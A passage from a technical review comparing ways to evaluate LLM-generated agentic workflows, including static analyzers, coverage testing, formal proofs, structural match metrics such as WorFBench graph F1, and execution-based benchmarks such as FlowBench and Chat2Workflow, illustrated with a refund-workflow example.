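Chen and colleagues provide better evidence on real defects. They collected 861 reports from the issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs. Only about a quarter of these bugs were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on how steps behave. For example, when two parallel steps write to the same variable, one result may silently overwrite the other. The graph shows that both steps write to the variable, but whether data is lost depends on the rule for merging their results.

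Their analyzer, APSIS, therefore adds information such as merging rules, required inputs and the role of each step to the graph. The researchers tested it on 135 buggy workflows and the corrected version of each.

| Method | Bugs found | Corrected versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| Analyzer that uses only the graph's shape | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |
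| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows. But the 84 percent doesn't apply to workflow failures in general, because the researchers included only bugs that leave a recognizable pattern in the workflow's static description. A date check with the wrong limit would probably leave no such pattern.

### Using the graph to measure test coverage

The graph can also show which parts of a workflow the tests have exercised. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) apply this to ten systems in which several agents use tools and hand tasks to each other along declared connections. These systems are looser than a fixed workflow because a model decides at each point which connection to use. The researchers derived 403 obligations for the tests: reach each of 49 agents, use each of 65 allowed connections between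 an agent and a tool, make each of 41 handoffs, and probe each of 248 forbidden connections.

For each obligation, a language model writes a user message that should trigger the connection without naming the tool or agent. The system runs the message with dummy tools and checks the trace for the connection. If it's missing, the model revises the message, up to a total of five attempts. In one case, an assistant was supposed to hand Spanish speakers to a colleague. It answered the first three requests itself and made the handoff only when the fourth asked for a reply in Spanish or for someone who could help in Spanish.

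The tests triggered 45 of the 65 allowed tool connections and 31 of the 41 handoffs. The abstract gives higher counts, 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but these don't match the totals for the ten systems, and the results for the individual systems add up to the lower counts. Many of the misses involved tools several handoffs away from the start or agents with overlapping roles. The tests also got agents to attempt 23 of the 248 forbidden calls. All results come from single runs with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model, so current models may behave quite differently.

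If no test has used a connection, the test suite provides no evidence about it. But using a connection once doesn't show that it gives the right result. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made a tool return malformed data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible answer. The test still passed, because it required only that the agent call the tool, finish without crashing, write a reply and keep the raw error message out of it. Four of the ten systems had a count of zero for forbidden calls, which means only that the attempts failed.

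Coverage also can't reveal a step that the builder left out. In variant B of the refund workflow, one order in good condition and one damaged order exercise every step and branch. Neither order is late, but coverage is still complete because the missing date check adds no step or branch to cover. Searching for a path around the date check finds the fault, because the rule requiring that check comes from the refund policy, not the workflow.

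### What happens inside a step

A proof about the graph doesn't cover what happens inside each step. It can establish that a date check precedes every payment, but not that the check uses the correct limit of 30 days rather than 60. If the step is ordinary code, the evaluator can read it or test it separately. But if it calls a language model or an outside service whose code is closed, that part of the workflow remains a black box even in a white-box evaluation.

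*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. Forty-eight percent of the models' outputs can affect which operations run next or are run as code. An ordinary function's code determines what it returns, so a developer can establish in advance that the result will meet some condition. A model's reply is guaranteed to meet that condition only if the surrounding program checks it.

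The programs had checks both before and after the call at 82 percent of the call sites, but many were inadequate. STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". The code rejects only replies that begin with "No", so it would approve a topic if the model wrote "This is not appropriate". A search of STORM's graph would show that the check is in the right place but would not reveal this flaw.

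To judge whether the checks were adequate, Weng and colleagues had an AI agent derive the conditions each call should meet from a description of its purpose, without access to the code. Human reviewers then checked these conditions. The programs failed to fully enforce 63 percent of them, and only 5.3 percent of call sites met all of their conditions. These figures depend on how demanding the derived conditions are, but some of the gaps were exploitable. The researchers grouped the exploitable gaps into 60 mechanisms and triggered 38 of them at runtime. Small code changes that enforced the missing conditions stopped all 38.

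In the refund workflow, the developer can use code to require the model that looks at the photographs to return one of two labels, and can give that model no access to the payment tool. The model then can't issue a refund itself, whatever a customer writes on the photograph. It can still choose the wrong label, and the developer can't detect that by inspecting the graph or checking the output's format.

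*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) translates workflows into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. It gives each step a list of conditions that must hold before the step runs and a list that the step should establish. The proof shows that the workflow establishes what each step needs before that step runs. It explicitly assumes that each model step can do its job when its conditions are met. The method can find, for example, a verification step that needs details from an earlier step but has no access to that part of the conversation.

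The researchers compared three workflows that passed this check with three that failed it, on each of two benchmarks and with five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58 percent on average and the failing ones 43 percent. On 100 questions about AI papers, the averages were 37 and 28 percent. With only three workflows per group, some of the difference may come from other features of those workflows. The passing workflows did not solve 42 percent of the programming problems, so the assumption about model steps didn't always hold. The failing workflows also solved many tasks, and Wang and colleagues note that a workflow that fails the check can still produce a correct answer.

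*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a system for healthcare workflows, still in development, that has the same boundary. The system's diagrams put the steps it can verify in separate lanes from external systems, AI decisions and human judgments, which "remain assumptions". The researchers have not yet evaluated the verified part. Their pilot completed 97 percent of 8,728 runs, but it used a prototype without that part, and a completed run can still have an incorrect result.

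### Proving that two workflows are equivalent

No algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a generated workflow always gives the same results as an evaluator's reference workflow. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. For example, a generated workflow could copy the reference refund workflow but add a first step that runs some other program to the end and discards its result. It would behave like the reference only if that other program eventually stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether two workflows are equivalent could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in 1936.

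The theorem doesn't rule out proofs in particular cases, or a general method for programs of a restricted form. *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (Smolka, Foster and colleagues, 2019) gives such a method for programs built from actions, if-else branches and while loops. The method treats every action as a name with an unknown effect, so it finds two programs equivalent exactly when they give the same results whatever the actions do. For a fixed set of yes-or-no conditions, its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the programs.

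For example, one workflow may end both branches with the same notification step, while another joins the branches and then notifies the customer once. The method proves these equivalent, so an evaluator can accept the difference without knowing what the tools do.

Variant A of the refund workflow would not pass. It swaps the date check and the condition check, and if both are tool calls with unknown effects, the first might change data that the second reads. It also combines computing and issuing the refund, which the method would treat as a new, unrelated action. To prove A equivalent to the reference, the evaluator has to specify that both checks only read data and that the combined step does the same as the two it replaces. If the workflows and a model of their tools together have a finite number of states, a program can decide whether the two workflows are equivalent by comparing them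 in every state. The result holds for the real tools only if the model describes them correctly.

A difference in structure therefore doesn't prove a difference in function. If the method of Smolka and colleagues classifies two workflows as different, their results would differ with some conceivable set of tools, but perhaps not with the tools the shop uses. A structural match score is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't establish whether any of the differences can change the result. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a workflow is correct, since two identical graphs can contain different prompts or time limits. Workflows that resemble the reference more closely may still work more often, but only experiments can establish that.

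## Experiments on structural match to a reference workflow

Evaluators use a structural match score as a substitute for running the workflow because it takes less compute. The score is a good substitute only if it drops slightly for harmless changes to the workflow and sharply for harmful ones.

### How WorFBench computes the match

*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WorFBench, a benchmark whose scores several later studies adapt. It has 2,146 test tasks, including calls to software functions, chores in a simulated household and everyday how-to questions. GPT-4 helped write the reference workflows from known solutions, and people checked those in the test set.

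The calculation first aligns the steps of the two workflows, because they rarely describe the same step in the same words. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each description into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how close the descriptions are in meaning. Pairs with a similarity below 0.6 can't match. From the remaining pairs, an algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

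The evaluator then looks for the largest common induced subgraph. This is the largest set of matched steps in which any two steps have a direct connection in one workflow exactly when they have the same connection, in the same direction, in the other. If this set has k steps, then

precision = k / |V_generated|, recall = k / |V_reference|,

where |V| is the number of steps in a workflow. Graph F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

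F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2k / (|V_generated| + |V_reference|).

The chain version compares only the order of the steps, not their connections. It replaces k with l, the length of the longest sequence of matched steps that appear in the same relative order in both workflows. If the reference allows several orders because some steps don't depend on each other, the evaluator tries up to 20 of them and keeps the best result.

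GPT-4 averaged 0.67 on the chain score and 0.52 on the graph score. Qiao and colleagues conclude that models from 2024 were far from usable as workflow planners. That conclusion depends on whether a workflow with a low score is a bad one.

### Scoring the refund variants

The reference refund workflow has six steps in sequence. Variant A harmlessly swaps the date and condition checks and merges computing the refund with issuing it. Variant B is defective because it omits the date check. Both variants have five steps. The calculation below excludes start and end markers and aligns A's merged step with "issue refund".

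In A, the swap changes every direct connection among the lookup and the two checks, so the common subgraph can include only one of these three steps. The date check also leads directly to the merged step, unlike in the reference. The best remaining set is the lookup, the issuing and the notification, so k = 3. In B, the lookup leads directly to the condition check, a connection the reference lacks, so one of those two steps must be left out. The other four steps remain, so k = 4.

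| | Variant A (harmless) | Variant B (no date check) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Graph F1 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Longest sequence in the right order | 4 | 5 |
| Chain F1 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 10/11 = 0.91 |

Both scores rank the defective workflow above the harmless one. The graph score does so because it compares direct connections, and swapping two neighboring steps changes more of them than removing one step does. It also gives every step the same weight, including those that protect the shop's money. The swap alone would score 8/12, or 0.67, which is still below B. The merge alone would score 0.73, the same as leaving out the date check.

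A better reference helps only partly. If it shows the two checks as independent, both following the lookup and leading to the computation, the chain score no longer penalizes the swap, and A and B tie at 0.91. Graph F1 is still higher for B (0.91) than for A (0.73).

RobustFlow, by Xu and colleagues, compares workflows from repeated and reworded requests. It uses a more tolerant graph score that depends only on whether one step comes anywhere before another, so an extra step in between does not lower the score. If the evaluator counts only the steps that a workflow shares with the reference, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.0, because all the steps B kept are in the right order.

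### An experiment with deliberately altered workflows

One example can't establish how often such reversals happen. The largest controlled test of structural and related scores is *WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois. It used 4,973 reference workflows with at least five steps from WorFBench's training data. A language model made nine variants of each workflow, 44,757 in total, by deleting steps, merging steps, or rewording their descriptions without changing the meaning. Each type of change was applied to 10, 30 and 50 percent of the steps. Software checked that the number of changed steps was right, and the researchers found one error in the 90 variants they inspected by hand.

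The study then compared every variant with its original on seven metrics. Graph F1 and Chain F1 are the WorFBench scores with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.8. BLEU and GLEU count the words and short phrases that two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of the words. Kendall's τ measures how well the order of the steps agrees. The last metric is a grade from 0 to 5 by GPT-4o, which was given both workflows and a rubric.

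For each metric, Kanda and colleagues calculate a sensitivity, the average rate at which the score falls as the share of changed steps grows:

Δ = 2.5 × (mean score at 10% − mean score at 50%).

A sensitivity of 1 means that the score falls by 0.1 for every additional 10 percent of steps changed.

| Metric | Steps deleted | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
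| Kendall's τ | 0.94 | 1.42 | 0.02 |
| Graph F1 and Chain F1 (same values) | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GLEU | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| BLEU | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

An ideal metric would fall steeply when steps are removed and stay the same when they are reworded. Kendall's τ and the GPT-4o judge come closest on average, but the judge barely distinguished moderate from severe deletions. Its mean score was 0.64 after mild deletions, 0.36 after moderate ones and 0.32 after severe ones. BLEU falls sharply with rewording, so a low score can mean either that a step is missing or that it has only been described differently.

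Graph F1 and Chain F1 fall almost linearly as more steps are deleted, with means of 0.90, 0.76 and 0.61. The first value is close to 10/11, the F1 obtained by counting one missing step out of six. Under the induced-subgraph rule, deleting a step from the middle of a six-step chain should give 0.73, as in variant B. Either most deletions were near the ends of the chains or the implementation was more lenient than the definition.

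### Turning a score into an alarm

A team that regenerates a workflow, for example after switching to a new model, must decide whether to use the new version. To help with this decision, Kanda and colleagues recommend an alarm for missing steps when Graph or Chain F1 is below 0.75, for merged steps when Kendall's τ is below 0.65, and for changed descriptions when BLEU or GLEU is below 0.70. They chose these thresholds based on the average scores, then measured how often each alarm would go off for individual variants.

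| Alarm | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 10% merged | 50% reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph/Chain F1 < 0.75 | 2.9% | 58.4% | 15.0% | 21.5% |
| Kendall's τ < 0.65 | 4.3% | 70.5% | 21.0% | 1.7% |
| BLEU/GLEU < 0.70 | 13.5% | 92.2% | 6.5% | 91.8% |

The alarm for missing steps does not go off for 41.6 percent of the variants that have lost 30 percent of their steps, and it does go off for 21.5 percent of the heavily reworded variants, which have lost no steps. The alarm for merged steps goes off for 21.0 percent of the mildest merges, which the researchers meant to let through. The order-based alarm catches more of the 30 percent deletions than the structural one and gives far fewer false alarms on rewording, so it may be the better choice for missing steps too.

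The low rates for 10 percent deletions are by design, since Kanda and colleagues treat such changes as mild. But 77 percent of the workflows have only five to seven steps, so a "10 percent" deletion removes one whole step from them. In the refund workflow, that step could be the date check. A check that flags only 2.9 percent of such variants offers almost no protection against the omission of one critical step.

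The false alarms on reworded steps come mostly from the alignment. When a paraphrase pushes the similarity of two descriptions below 0.8, the evaluator treats the step as missing, although the graph hasn't changed. Graph F1 fell below 1.0 for 20, 42 and 59 percent of the reworded variants when 10, 30 and 50 percent of the steps were reworded, and the lowest score was 0.27. A lower threshold would reduce these errors but would also match more steps that only sound similar.

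Kanda and colleagues suggest that teams can adjust the thresholds or require two metrics to fall together before raising an alarm, and can repeat the procedure on their own workflows. The work grew out of operating LLexus, a Microsoft incident-response system. An engineer reviews each LLexus workflow before use, so an alarm leads to a closer look, not necessarily a rejection.

### No variant was executed

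The main limitation of WorkflowPerturb is that nobody ran any of the 44,757 variants. Kanda and colleagues explain that no shared test environment could run workflows from such different domains. About 86 percent come from WikiHow articles and the simulated household, and many of their steps are plain-language instructions such as "find the remote control".

The error rates above therefore measure how well the scores match the share of steps the researchers changed, not how well they reflect whether the workflow still works. By construction, a workflow with 30 percent of its steps merged should score 0.7. The researchers justify this by arguing that each step should correspond to one tool call, so merging loses detail. But a merged step may do the same job, as in variant A, and flagging it would then be a false alarm. A deleted step may also have been unnecessary.

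The experiment also doesn't test added steps, reordered steps, wrong dependencies or wrong tools. It can't show how the metrics would treat A's swapped checks, or a date check with a limit of 60 days instead of 30. It also provides little evidence on long workflows, since only 13 of the originals have 20 or more steps.

The experiment shows that the scores vary with the amount of change, at different rates for different kinds of change. To find out whether the scores also predict failure, someone would have to damage workflows in the same controlled way and then run them.

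### How much structure varies on its own

A low match score is less informative because a builder often produces different structures for the same task. RobustFlow reports consistency as low as 0.60 for an unchanged request. Random sampling alone doesn't explain this variation, because Xu and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words.

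The full study covers 1,255 tasks in programming, mathematics and question answering, each with five altered versions of the request. Some paraphrase the request or add a compatible requirement, and others randomly insert, delete or swap words but leave the essential parts intact. Under the heaviest noise, ScoreFlow's consistency fell to 0.49 while AFlow's rose to 0.65, apparently because AFlow used a generic template that depends less on the details of the request. A high consistency score can therefore mean that a builder ignores part of the request.

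Xu and colleagues also trained builders in different ways and ran the resulting workflows on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. This is one of the few direct comparisons between structural consistency and the results of running the workflows.

| Training | Step consistency | Graph consistency | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.58 | 71.3% |
| Examples, then preference for high execution scores | 0.49 | 0.53 | 86.8% |
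| Examples, then preference for consistent structure as well as execution quality | 0.88 | 0.85 | 81.9% |

The builder with the least consistent structures solved the most problems. The most consistent builder still did much better than the untrained one, so consistency wasn't a sign of poor quality. The consistency scores compare a builder's workflows with each other, not with an accepted reference. Still, they show that a builder can change the shape of its workflows a great deal and improve its results.

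Traces can also vary between runs of the same problem. In *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues (2025) gave a calculator agent 50 arithmetic problems and ran each one five times. The agent split each problem into parts and planned the order of the calculations itself. The researchers compared the runs by graph-edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph of steps into another. They report an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 63 percent on this measure.

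On the same problems, accuracy varied by 0 percent between repetitions. The agent took different routes to equally accurate answers, so a comparison with any one route would have penalized the others for no functional reason. But cost varied by 43 percent, which a test of the answers alone would have missed. When the problems were in words instead of symbols, structural variability was almost the same, at 64 percent, but accuracy varied by 19 percent. Structural variability therefore didn't indicate whether the answers were stable. The experiment used a single small agent that made a new plan for each run, and a fixed workflow would vary much less.

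### What happened with database queries and code

Researchers who generate database queries and programs faced the same choice earlier. In text-to-SQL, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The field moved from matching queries to executing them, but not directly. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) traces comparisons of query results back to 1996. In 2018, however, the influential benchmark Spider adopted exact set match, which splits two queries into clauses and checks whether the clauses are the same.

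Exact set match, which compares queries clause by clause, rejects correct queries that use a different construction. To find the latest date in a table, one query can ask for the maximum, while another can sort the dates from latest to earliest and take the first. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured the errors on 21 sets of model-written queries. Exact set match wrongly rejected 2.6 percent of queries on average and 8.1 percent in the worst case. Running each query on a single database was no improvement. It wrongly accepted 6.5 percent on average, because a wrong query can return the right rows by chance.

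They ran each query on several databases chosen to expose mistakes. To choose these databases, they first made small changes to each reference query, such as replacing "at least 34" with "more than 34" or dropping a condition, which produced an average of 94 altered queries per reference query. Then they generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout and kept a small selection that distinguished the altered queries from the original. They checked 100 model-written queries that this test accepted and exact set match rejected, and all 100 were correct.

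The method was later adopted for Spider, and according to *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023), the benchmark's "execution accuracy" now refers to accuracy on these test suites. The same idea would work for the refund workflow. Dropping one step from the reference produces variant B, and an evaluator would then look for an order that the two workflows handle differently, such as one from last year. The reference helps the evaluator choose tests, but the builder doesn't have to copy its structure.

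Both kinds of error have become more common with newer models. In *ETM*, Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) found that exact set match wrongly rejected up to 28.9 percent of queries, while execution on the benchmarks' databases wrongly accepted up to 23.0 percent. Exact set match wrongly rejected queries from general-purpose models most often because these models don't imitate the style of the reference queries. Part of the 28.9 percent comes from a parser that couldn't read many of the more complex queries.

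Their alternative also compares structure, but it ignores some differences that don't affect the result. It converts both queries into trees and applies 26 equivalence rules in addition to basic clean-up. One rule treats counting all rows and counting the dogs' ID numbers as the same if the database doesn't allow an empty ID. With these rules, wrong acceptances fell to at most 0.3 percent and wrong rejections to at most 2.7 percent. The researchers developed the rules by examining mismatches from the same models, so the error rates may be higher on other models. No algorithm can recognize every pair of equivalent queries, but a workflow evaluator could use similar rules, for example that two checks can be swapped if both only read data. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) concludes that no single metric is enough in practice.

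Before 2021, researchers often scored generated programs with BLEU, a metric designed for machine translation. That year, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs a function on a given input and checks the result. They found that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. Unit tests then became the standard way to compare code-writing models.

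Both precedents support running the product, but this was easy in both cases because an evaluator can query a database copy or call a Python function thousands of times without consequences. To run a workflow that issues payments and writes to customers just as safely, someone has to build simulated versions of every system it touches.

### The case for structural scores

Evaluators can compute a structural score without running the workflow, and they can reject some workflows without a reference. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) compares models that write workflows for a business platform. Of 108 workflows from GPT-4o, 17.3 percent had structural errors that made them unusable. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly the same similarity score until the researchers scored these workflows as zero, which put GPT-4o clearly behind.

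A workflow can pass a structural comparison and still fail to run. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) reports that Alam and Roy found GPT-4o reached 93 percent structural accuracy on workflows for Galaxy, a platform for biological data analysis, but none of the generated workflows ran without manual correction.

The comparison can also locate an error. A failed refund test shows only that the result is wrong, while aligning variant B with the reference leaves a single reference step unmatched, "check date". For variant A, the unmatched step is "compute refund", and a reviewer can quickly see that the merged step covers it. The list of unmatched steps is more useful here than the F1 score, which ranks the two workflows in the wrong order. Qiao and colleagues manually reviewed GPT-4's low-scoring workflows in a similar way and found steps that were too coarse or too vague,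 wrong dependencies and wrong formatting, each of which needs a different correction.

The alignment also finds omissions that tests rarely expose. A few random orders will often miss B's defect, but comparing B with the reference reveals the missing step without testing a late order, as long as the reference contains that step and the alignment matches steps correctly. This matters most for steps that have no effect in ordinary cases. Xu and colleagues note that some builders produce compact workflows that score well on standard tests but omit verification or error handling.

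The strongest result in favor of structural matching comes from the FlowMind experiments. Liu and colleagues had an agent carry out each task with tools and then summarize what it had done as a workflow. In 71 cases the agent completed the task but produced a graph judged incorrect against the reference, and none of those workflows passed the black-box test. In the 44 cases where both the execution and the graph were correct, the pass rate was 89.5 percent. An incorrect graph was therefore a reliable sign of failure in this experiment. But the comparison also considers how a workflow behaves at each decision, so it can catch errors that counting matched steps would miss. If any of the workflows were harmless rearrangements like variant A, they must have been judged correct, because every workflow judged incorrect failed.

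## Benchmarks that run the generated workflow

In FlowBench, the benchmark behind that result, Liu and colleagues run each workflow to decide whether it is correct and compare graphs only for diagnosis. Two other benchmarks also run what the builder delivers. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has models write workflows for Dify and Coze, two platforms on which companies assemble workflows from ready-made steps. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents build or extend whole agents for recurring jobs. Such an agent leaves more decisions to a model at run time than a fixed workflow does, but its builder must likewise meet a request from which it sees only a few examples.

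| | FlowBench | Chat2Workflow | AgentSWE (creation and editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
| Size | 141 problems, 694 tests | 79 instructions, 237 tests | 20 tasks, 120 held-out cases |
| Hidden from the builder | tests, a worked solution, the tools' code | tests and reference answers | held-out cases and the scoring rubric |
| What the grader sees | the final output | the graph's format and logic, then the output | the output, the trace and the final state |
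| Cases per delivery | about five, and all must match | three, each counted separately | six, averaged with partial credit |

Even six passes in a row only put an upper bound of 39 percent on a workflow's failure rate, so all three benchmarks are better evidence about builders than about any single workflow.

### FlowBench and the argument for functional correctness

Language models generated the FlowBench problems, which cover arithmetic, data processing, text manipulation and logic. Easy problems need a straight sequence of two to four tool calls, with seven to nine tools available. Hard problems need both branches and loops, with about 30 tools available. The builder gets a description of the problem, documentation for the tools and usually two or three worked examples. Liu and colleagues report their main results on 141 problems that a Claude model could solve, so failures are unlikely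 to be due to impossible tasks.

In their white-box protocol, the evaluator rewrites the reference and the generated graph in a common form, so that step names, layout and the notation of conditions don't matter, and compares them in three ways:

- Structural congruence measures how many steps, connections and branches the two graphs share.
- Behavioral equivalence reduces each graph to a finite state machine and checks that both make the same transitions and take the same actions under every condition.
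- Path sufficiency lists every possible route through each graph. The generated workflow must cover all the important routes of the reference and add no others.

A final score combines the three results. If applied literally, the behavior and path checks would penalize variant A of the refund workflow, which tests the item's condition before the date and so reaches the same refund by different paths. The harder problems also contain loops, so listing every path requires a limit on how many times a loop can repeat.

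In the black-box protocol, strong models turn each problem into concrete inputs and use verified tools to compute the expected answers. The workflow's answers must match these exactly.

Liu and colleagues chose the black-box protocol as their main measure for several reasons. Conditions can be equivalent even when they look different, and similar-looking graphs can behave differently in rare cases. Evaluators usually can't see the code of business tools, so they often can't tell whether two sequences of calls have the same effect. Even experts find it hard to decide whether two branching workflows agree on every path, and Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect language models to do so at scale. Test cases are also easier to produce than reference workflows, and a person can check an expected answer more easily than a graph.

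The arguments about equivalent conditions and hidden tools are sound, because opaque steps and undecidability limit any method of comparing workflows. The claim about experts is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often people or models get such comparisons wrong.

### What the FlowBench results support

FlowMind, the paper's own method, has the model do the task first and then write the workflow in a second stage, where it can use only functions for building graphs. In either stage, the model can decide step by step or plan first. The table gives the results for GPT-5 from February 2026, including one-stage methods in which the model does the task and builds the graph together.

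| How GPT-5 worked | Valid graphs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, step by step | 66.7% | 26.2% |
| One stage, plan first | 76.6% | 32.6% |
| Task step by step, graph step by step | 94.3% | 23.4% |
| Task with a plan, graph step by step | 84.9% | 22.7% |
| Task step by step, graph with a plan | 82.3% | 41.8% |
| Task with a plan, graph with a plan | 80.9% | 35.5% |

The last row shows the version that Liu and colleagues use by default. It produced valid graphs for 114 of the 141 problems but solved only 50, so at least 64 valid graphs gave a wrong answer on some test. Across the six methods, the two with the most valid graphs solved the fewest problems, so choosing a method by graph validity would have meant choosing one of the worst.

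One problem asks for a repeated numerical calculation with square roots. A plan-first builder took 15 graph-building actions without calling the mathematical functions. Its graph was structurally valid, but the workflow passed none of the tests. A two-stage builder tried the functions first, and its workflow passed every test.

The results that seemed to favor structural matching come from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The full table also includes attempts in which the model didn't complete the task.

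| Task completed | Graph correct | Cases | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 44 | 89.5% |
| yes | no | 71 | 0.0% |
| no | yes | 3 | 46.7% |
| no | no | 82 | 0.0% |

The cases in the table add up to 200, but the text describes the set of 141. The table therefore seems to include problems that the Claude model could not solve, some of which may be faulty.

None of the 153 workflows with an incorrect graph passed a single test, but the paper doesn't define "correct" precisely enough to interpret this result. We would expect some of these workflows to pass some tests, since a defective workflow like variant B still handles most orders properly. Yet every partial success in the table belongs to a graph classified as correct. This pattern could arise if "incorrect" included graphs that were missing or couldn't run, because those fail every test automatically. It could also arise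 if the test results influenced the classification. The zeros are therefore much weaker evidence for structural matching than they appear.

The argument for functional correctness rests on two claims, that a plausible graph can fail and that a graph that differs from the reference can work. The GPT-5 results strongly support the first claim. FlowBench provides no evidence for the second, since no workflow with an incorrect graph passed any test. Evidence for it comes from García-Carrasco and colleagues, whose repeated builds differed in shape but all solved their held-out cases.

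The black-box verdict also has weaknesses. Models wrote the expected answers, so an answer may reflect a misreading of the problem, and exact matching will then reject a workflow that solves the problem correctly. Keeping only the problems that Claude solved probably removed many such errors, but this check isn't fully independent because Claude and Qwen models also generated the dataset. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their validation may also have removed valid but unusual workflows.

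About five tests per problem were enough to expose most of the failures in this benchmark, because the failures were severe. GPT-5's default version solved 35.5 percent of problems and passed 36.9 percent of individual tests, so the workflows that failed must have passed only about 2 percent of their tests. The same number of tests would be much less likely to catch a workflow with one missing condition.

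### Chat2Workflow: from valid to working

Chat2Workflow is closer to commercial practice. Three computer science students turned real Dify and Coze workflows into 27 tasks, each a conversation of two to four rounds. In one task, a user asks for a workflow that writes a study plan based on someone's interests, goals and available time. In the next round, the user asks for the workflow to generate a full tutorial, chapter by chapter. The builder sees the conversation so far and documentation for 20 types of step, and must produce a complete workflow after each message.

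The pass rate is the share of instructions for which the workflow clears four checks:

1. The reply has the required format.
2. The platform can import the workflow.
3. The input and output variables match the request.
4. A judge, GPT-5.1, finds that the graph agrees with the steps and design that the builder announced, and that all the required types of step are present.

The resolve rate is the share of test cases in which the workflow runs and produces an acceptable result. If the result includes text, GPT-5.1 compares it with the request and, for tasks with a definite answer, with a reference answer.

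| Model (April 2026) | Pass rate | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.17% | 60.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.31% | 47.96% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.20% | 46.55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.51% | 47.40% |
| GLM-4.6 | 62.45% | 35.02% |

All 15 models scored lower on the resolve rate, partly because of the benchmark's design. Zhong and colleagues describe the evaluation as progressive, which implies that a workflow must pass the first stage before its test results count. The size of the drop is more informative. If only passing workflows can resolve a test, the passing workflows from Gemini 3 Pro Preview resolved about 75 percent of their tests, and those from GLM-4.6 resolved 56 percent.

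On Chat2Workflow, the two measures rank the 15 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is partly automatic, since a model with few valid workflows can't resolve many tests, but someone who only wanted to know which model generally builds better workflows could have skipped most of the runs. Validity is not enough for deciding whether to accept a particular workflow, because about a quarter of the tests failed even for the best model's valid workflows. On FlowBench, the validity of the graphs was misleading even for comparing methods.

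In the Developer domain, which covers software design and similar jobs, GLM-4.6 had a higher pass rate than its successor GLM-4.7 (45.83 against 41.67 percent) but a much lower resolve rate (5.55 against 19.45 percent). Zhong and colleagues conclude that training a model to produce the right format may not make its workflows more useful. However, the domain has only eight instructions, which each model attempted three times, so the pass rates correspond to 11 and 10 successes in 24 attempts. The resolve rates differ more, at 4 against 14 of 72 tests, but these tests come from the same eight instructions.

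Neither measure is entirely black-box or entirely strict. In the study-plan task, GLM-4.6 failed because its graph contained two types of step that it had not announced. The builder's reply was inconsistent, but the workflow itself might have run. By contrast, Kimi-K2-Instruct connected a loop to the steps inside it, which the platform forbids, so its workflow couldn't run. A workflow that reaches the right result by another route could also fail because it lacks a required type of step.

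The grading of files, by contrast, is too lenient. If a workflow returns a document, an image or a recording, the evaluator checks only the file type, and the judge is instructed to ignore requirements about files. A workflow that returns only a PDF can therefore resolve a test even if the PDF is about the wrong subject. The true share of working results is probably somewhat lower than the resolve rates, especially in domains where most outputs are files. For text, three reviewers independently agreed with the judge in 93 percent of 463 sampled verdicts. They had read the judge's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree.

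Structural checks were still useful during construction. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 written guidelines, up to five attempts per workflow and automatic repairs for common mistakes, such as steps in an impossible order. GPT-5.1's resolve rate rose by 4.8 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's rose by 6.1 points to about 53 percent. The checks could not repair most of GPT-5.2's remaining failures.

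### AgentSWE: visible and held-out cases

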